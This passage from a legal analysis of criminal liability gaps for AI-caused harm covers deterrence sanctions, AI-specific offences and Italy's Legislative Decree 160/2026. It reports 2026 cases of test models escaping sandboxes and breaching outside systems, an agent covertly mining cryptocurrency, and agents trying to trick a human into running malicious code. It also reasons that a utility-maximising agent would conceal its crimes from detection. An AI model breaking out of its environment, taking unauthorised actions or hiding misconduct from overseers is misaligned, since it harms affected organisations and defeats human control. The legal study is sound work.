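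Irreducibility can also arise because the police cannot find the culprit, as when the creator of a computer virus remains anonymous. Abbott and Sarch mostly set this aside, since it also happens without AI. Somebody is guilty in such a case, so it is a failure of detection rather than a responsibility gap.

Their clearest example of irreducible conduct is a shopping program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, has it shipped to student housing, and students die. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care. They are not liable through innocent agency, because they did not intend or foresee the harm, and they are not liable for negligence, because the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. Constructive liability also fails, because there is no underlying crime to base it on.

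Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, divide the harms AI systems cause into easy, medium and hard cases, and argue that only the hard ones leave a culpability gap. In hard cases, they say, no human has the corresponding mens rea, because nobody planned the harmful act or could even foresee it. But an act that nobody planned can still be foreseeable. The careless artists could have foreseen the drug purchase, but they still lack the intention that the offence may require. If a hard case must be unforeseeable, the category excludes cases like this one, where there is also a gap on Lagioia and Sartor's analysis.

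### Whether the gap is a failure of criminal law

One reply is that the gap doesn't need to be filled. Criminal law exists to convict the guilty, and if no agent is culpable, no guilty person has escaped conviction. Similarly, when a falling tree kills someone and nobody is at fault, the lack of a conviction doesn't show a defect in the law of homicide.

Sachoulidou makes a similar point about causation. If a system is so unpredictable that nobody can establish a causal link between a person's conduct and the harm, she thinks it best to accept the gap. Criminal law is fragmentary, in that it covers only some of the harms people suffer, and convicting someone on an oversimplified account of causation would violate the principle that punishment requires guilt. She still ends by calling for legislation, partly because victims would otherwise have no remedy in criminal law.

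The reply is persuasive as a defence of blameless individuals, but it does less to address the incentives of those who deploy AI systems. Unlike a tree, a trading program is run for someone's benefit, and its owner may profit from market manipulation that would put a human trader in prison. Nerantzi and Sartor report the worry that deployers could use a system's autonomy as a "liability shield". A legislature could accept that nobody deserves punishment for a particular crime and still want to make such crimes less common.

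### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) called the breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack". Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

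The first two scenarios do not fit, because nothing in these accounts suggests that either company wanted its models to enter outside systems. The fourth does not fit either, because the companies were not planning another crime. The remaining possibilities are carelessness and no human fault. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which suggests carelessness. The OpenAI case depends on whether a reasonably careful laboratory would have built a more secure test environment.

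The models' mens rea is a separate question. On Lagioia and Sartor's account, a model that broke into a system to complete its task would have intended the entry, even if it did not aim to cause harm. But if it mistook the real system for part of the exercise, it was unaware of the facts that made the entry unauthorised.

Whether the companies should have foreseen the break-ins depends partly on how often models do such things. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs, about one in 23,500. A break-in was therefore very unlikely in any single run, but Anthropic should expect about six more if it repeated all the tests under the same conditions. That number could vary a lot because the six affected runs came from only three incidents. A court would find the risk much easier to foresee if it considered the whole testing programme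 rather than a single run.

Criminal law usually requires harm to be foreseeable in fairly specific terms. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that punishing people because an AI agent might conceivably do some kind of harm would amount to liability without fault. Sachoulidou likewise ties negligence to what a particular person could have foreseen in the circumstances. A measured rate of break-ins under known test conditions is much more specific than a general warning that AI is unpredictable, so a laboratory that ran similar tests today without better safeguards could not easily plead ignorance.

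It is weaker evidence about the original incidents, because Anthropic calculated the figures afterwards. There had been some warning, however, since Krook describes an earlier case in which an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in its tests, including an attempt to trick a human into running malicious code (Stanciuc 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). These findings came too late to show what the companies should have known before July, but they are relevant to later tests.

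Even clear proof of foreseeability might not lead to a conviction. Hacking offences generally require intentional access, so an employee who carelessly left a test environment connected to the internet would not be guilty of hacking. If the model intended the access, the gap is the same as in the case of the careless artists.

The European Commission is treating the incidents as a regulatory matter. In October, it asked both companies for information, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first steps under the EU's AI Act. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, though a spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

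The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that basis, the Commission could fine a company without proving that any employee intended a break-in.

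## How the law could respond

Fining a company is one way to respond to an AI crime when no individual is guilty. Lagioia and Sartor consider other responses, from keeping AI systems away from certain tasks to punishing the systems themselves.

### Restrictions and compensation

Lawmakers could limit the tasks that people give to AI systems, or require a human to approve certain steps. Lagioia and Sartor support this wherever a task might involve intentionally harming people, even lawfully. An AI security guard may misjudge a threat or use too much force, so they want a human to approve any potentially harmful defensive measure. These limits would be too restrictive as a general policy. Any agent that trades has opportunities to commit fraud, and any robot that moves among people has opportunities to injure them, so preventing every AI crime this way would mean giving up many useful applications.

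Civil liability leaves the systems in use and makes somebody pay for the damage. Users could be strictly liable, meaning without fault, as the owners of animals often are. Lagioia and Sartor identify three kinds of crime for which compensation is not enough. Some crimes, such as buying drugs, leave no individual with a loss to claim for. Some attempted crimes fail before they cause damage, as when a medical robot working for an insurance company tries to kill an expensive patient and a nurse notices the lethal drug in time. Other crimes are profitable even when offenders who are caught must compensate their victims. For example, if a fraud earns €10,000, costs its victims the same amount and is discovered one time in five, the expected compensation is only €2,000, so an agent that aims only to make money will keep committing it.

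Victims may be unable to win compensation through a civil claim. Abbott and Sarch point out that a negligence claim usually requires carelessness, and that product liability may require a defect in a commercial product, which could exclude AI that a company supplies as a service.

### Punishing the people behind the system

Lagioia and Sartor therefore propose new criminal liability for users and "controllers" who intentionally or negligently allow an AI system to develop criminal behaviour. This liability could apply even if the system has not yet harmed anyone.

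The law could create this liability by widening recklessness to include Ferzan's "opaque recklessness", which means knowing that one's conduct is risky without bringing to mind the specific nature of the risk. Artists who knew that their bot might make unlawful purchases would then be liable when it bought ecstasy, even if they had never thought of the drug.

The effect of widening recklessness would depend on the legal system. Lagioia and Sartor treat recklessness as equivalent to *dolus eventualis*, a continental concept that roughly means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. Continental lawyers generally class *dolus eventualis* as a form of intention, so widening it could help convict people of offences that require intention. English lawyers distinguish recklessness from intention, so widening recklessness would not help with those offences.

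It is also unclear how specific the user's awareness must be. When Lagioia and Sartor introduce the proposal, they require the user to know that the system might commit crimes of a certain kind, such as unlawful transactions. In their conclusion, deployers need only have "entertained the possibility" of AI crimes by their systems, a standard they would probably meet just by reading about such crimes.

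The broader version is open to Nerantzi and Sartor's objection that blaming people for an abstract possibility of harm resembles strict liability, which they think belongs in civil law. The objection is weaker against the narrower version, because someone who releases a bot knowing that it may well buy contraband is at fault.

Abbott and Sarch reject a similar offence, which would punish developers whose systems foreseeably pose a risk of some serious harm, even if nobody could foresee the specific risk. They note that most early internet developers would probably have been guilty of it.

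Giannini breaks the proposed offence into its elements and finds that Lagioia and Sartor never define "controller". This matters because developers and deployers control different things. A bank that buys a trading agent can decide which markets the agent enters, but may have no way to change how it chooses trades.

### Norm-followers and intelligent violation

Developers and deployers could also be liable for failing to give a system a normative architecture. A system with this architecture is called a normative agent. It represents norms, reasons with them and is motivated to comply, so it might refuse to commit fraud even when fraud would be most profitable.

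Some normative agents are norm-followers, whose designers build in the rules as fixed constraints. Others are capable of "intelligent violation", meaning they consider a norm and then decide whether to follow it. Lagioia and Sartor give the example of a self-driving car that encounters a group of pedestrians too late to stop. It can avoid them only by crossing a solid double line into the opposite lane. A strict norm-follower would stay in its lane and kill them, while a more flexible car would break the traffic rule. The flexible car could in principle rely on a legal justification such as necessity.

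It is hard to specify in advance which violations are intelligent. Giannini describes a driver who speeds, runs red lights and drives carefully along a sidewalk to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. A human driver understands why the emergency excuses these violations but would not excuse hitting someone.

An agent that can break rules to save lives can also break them for profit. Lagioia and Sartor compare such an agent to the "bad man" described by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when the sanction would outweigh the gain from breaking it. They also note that an agent could misunderstand a moral aim, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. They recommend great caution and would allow such agents to disregard the law only in very limited circumstances.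 In 2019 they knew of prototypes of such agents but no practical applications.

Lawmakers could tie the duty to install a normative architecture to technical standards and punish breaches whether or not the system caused harm. Developers would then know what the law required, which is an advantage over opaque recklessness. But somebody would have to write a standard that works, and it is hard to verify that a neural network has learned a prohibition and will comply with it in unfamiliar situations.

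### Abbott and Sarch's alternatives

Abbott and Sarch would extend criminal law with a constructive liability offence called "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI", for cases like that of the hackers and the electrical grid. Prosecutors would have to prove mens rea for the original crime but not for the further harm.

Abbott and Sarch cite a theory that such offences are justified if the original crime typically carries a risk of the same general type of harm. Burglary carries some risk of death, but stealing currency probably does not typically carry a risk of a power cut, so their example may fail the test.

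For hard AI crimes, where there is no original crime to build on, they suggest making a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI system. They considered a register but worried about its cost, because even simple systems might cause serious harm, so it might have to include every system. They prefer a default rule that would make the manufacturer or supplier responsible for a commercial product. For other systems, the Responsible Person would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer. This avoids the problem with "controller", because the law would specify in advance who had to supervise the system.

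The Responsible Person would commit a crime by negligently or recklessly failing in that duty. A gap would remain if the person supervised the system properly and it committed a crime anyway. Strict liability would close the gap, and Abbott and Sarch consider it, particularly for offences punishable only by fines. But they have serious reservations about convicting people without fault and do not think hard AI crime is yet a big enough problem to justify it.

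### Sanctions aimed at the machine

Lagioia and Sartor also explore punishing the AI system itself, though they do not advocate it and call the idea "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative" under present circumstances. A system might pay fines from a fund set up by its owner and topped up from its earnings. A court might ban it from a marketplace it valued, or order changes to how it makes decisions. Legal personhood in the thin sense would not be enough for fines, because the system would also have to be able to own assets. Reprogramming does not require personhood, since a court could order the owner to do it.

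Abbott and Sarch think a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI is possible, but conclude that punishing AI would be unjustified because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require. They worry, for instance, about "rights creep", in which machines given legal personhood just so that they can bear duties gradually acquire rights, as American corporations have.

Fines on users might achieve the same deterrence without making the machine a legal person. Lagioia and Sartor imagine a trading system whose goal is to maximise a pot of money. If it commits fraud, the state fines its user more than the fraud earned, and the user takes the fine out of the pot, perhaps automatically. A system that anticipates the deduction has a reason to avoid fraud. The user pays even if blameless, so the scheme is easier to defend as a charge for using the system than as a criminal punishment.

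### The deterrence model

Nerantzi and Sartor developed this idea into a separate system of sanctions for AI agents. They start from the economist Gary Becker's theory that criminals weigh what they expect to gain from a crime against what they expect to lose. Critics reply that real offenders often do not calculate this way, and that people have a moral right not to be used merely as instruments of deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a *machina economica*, their name for an AI agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Their model uses one kind, the *machina economicissima*, which considers only its user's interests.

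In Lagioia and Sartor's example, an AI trader can manipulate a market or trade honestly. Manipulation is worth 10 units if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because detection damages the trader's reputation. Honest trading is worth 2 either way. The trader expects a 20% chance of detection, so manipulation has an expected utility of (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 10) = 9.6, and it chooses to manipulate. A sanction of 100 would lead it to trade honestly instead.

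| Action | If detected (20%) | If undetected (80%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulation, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Honest trading | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Nerantzi and Sartor say that a criminal sanction should exceed both the harm to victims and the offender's gain. In this example, a sanction of 11 would exceed the gain but would not be enough. The trader expects to pay it only one time in five, so manipulation would still be worth 7.4. They do not calculate the smallest sanction that would work, but by their figures it must be more than 38, since 9.6 − (0.2 × 38) = 2.

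The model also depends heavily on detection. With the same figures and a sanction of 100, manipulation is worth 10 − 102*p*, where *p* is the probability of detection. This is more than 2 whenever *p* is below about 7.8%. If the trader could reduce the probability to 5%, manipulation would be worth 4.9, so hiding its conduct would be worthwhile at any cost below 2.9. An agent that maximises expected utility would therefore look for ways to conceal its crimes.

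Regulators could respond with larger sanctions, which would have to exceed 158 at a detection rate of 5%. But Nerantzi and Sartor give reasons to keep sanctions moderate. Regulators may mistakenly sanction an innocent agent. An agent may also have a good justification for breaking the law, such as necessity, and a *machina economicissima* can act on that justification only if the benefit outweighs the sanction.

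Nerantzi and Sartor accept that developers could simply forbid the trader to manipulate markets, making it what they call a *machina legalis*. But they see an advantage in using one mechanism for both profit and compliance, partly because it also works in civil law. An agent that treated every contract as unbreakable could not breach one and pay damages when that was more efficient, as American law generally allows. They also suggest a hybrid that would never commit homicide but would weigh the consequences of lesser violations.

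In 2020, Lagioia and Sartor saw a danger that an agent reasoning like Holmes's bad man would violate the law intelligently. Nerantzi and Sartor design their sanctions for this kind of agent. A regulator who cannot rely on every developer to build in respect for the law can sensibly assume that agents will reason this way, but the sanctions work only if the agent takes them into account. Agents of this kind were still rare in 2024. An agent built on a language model may not calculate expected utility, so its deployer would have to find another way to make the threat of a sanction influence its conduct.

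Nerantzi and Sartor keep this regime outside criminal law because it does not depend on blame. An agent's intentional conduct is enough to trigger a sanction, and users might ultimately have to pay civil sanctions even if their only fault was choosing to use the agent. Courts would still judge humans under the existing rules, including the culpability requirement.

Deployers would still have a duty of care. Where suitable technology exists, they would have to use an agent that includes sanctions in its calculations, one with overriding legal constraints, or one that combines the two. The normative architecture that the 2020 proposal would have required is now one of three options. Nerantzi and Sartor leave open whether deployers who fail in this duty should be criminally liable for accepting the risk.

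### What legislators have done

Most of these proposals would need legislation. Under the principle of legality, which Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects, the state may punish people only for conduct that was already a crime when they did it. Lagioia and Sartor compare AI crimes to computer crimes, for which legislatures had to create offences such as illegal access. Yet in their conclusion they also recommend "a broad interpretation" of recklessness. A court that widened it enough to include opaque recklessness might breach the principle they invoke.

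The European Union has concentrated on regulation and compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove civil claims, partly by presuming causation in some cases. It would not have created any criminal offences. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 directed the government to introduce, by decree, offences of omitting AI safety measures, rather than creating a general offence itself. While the law was still a bill, a paper from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, raised a concern about legality because the bill did not specify the type or maximum length of the penalties. The Italian constitution leaves it to parliament to decide what to punish and how.

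The decree now exists as Legislative Decree 160/2026, and its rules apply from 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). In civil cases, it presumes a causal link between a violation and the damage, much as the abandoned directive would have. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) describes the new Article 437-bis of the criminal code as the first general instrument on the safety of AI systems.

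Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains the offence from the government's draft. It applies to people who design, train, produce, market or professionally use AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. They commit a crime if they omit suitable technical safety measures or necessary human oversight and this creates a concrete danger. The penalty is one to five years in prison for endangering an individual's life or safety, and two to eight years for endangering public safety or the security of the state. Gross negligence is enough, though it reduces the penalty. In the final text, the government introduced a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

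Companies can also be liable, even if prosecutors cannot identify the individual offender. This would help when so many people worked on a system that nobody can establish who was at fault. Rinaldini hopes courts will not interpret gross negligence so broadly that it becomes strict liability in practice, because even diligent operators may struggle to predict what a complex system will do.

Like the 2020 proposal, the Italian offence punishes the omission of safeguards before anyone has suffered harm. The developers of a medical robot that tried to kill a patient could be guilty even if a nurse stopped it, provided their gross negligence had created the danger. They would not be guilty if they had taken suitable precautions, even if the robot killed the patient. Market manipulation would normally fall outside the offence because it does not endanger life, public safety or the state. Law 132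 separately increased the penalties for manipulating markets with AI, but a court can still impose them only on a guilty human.
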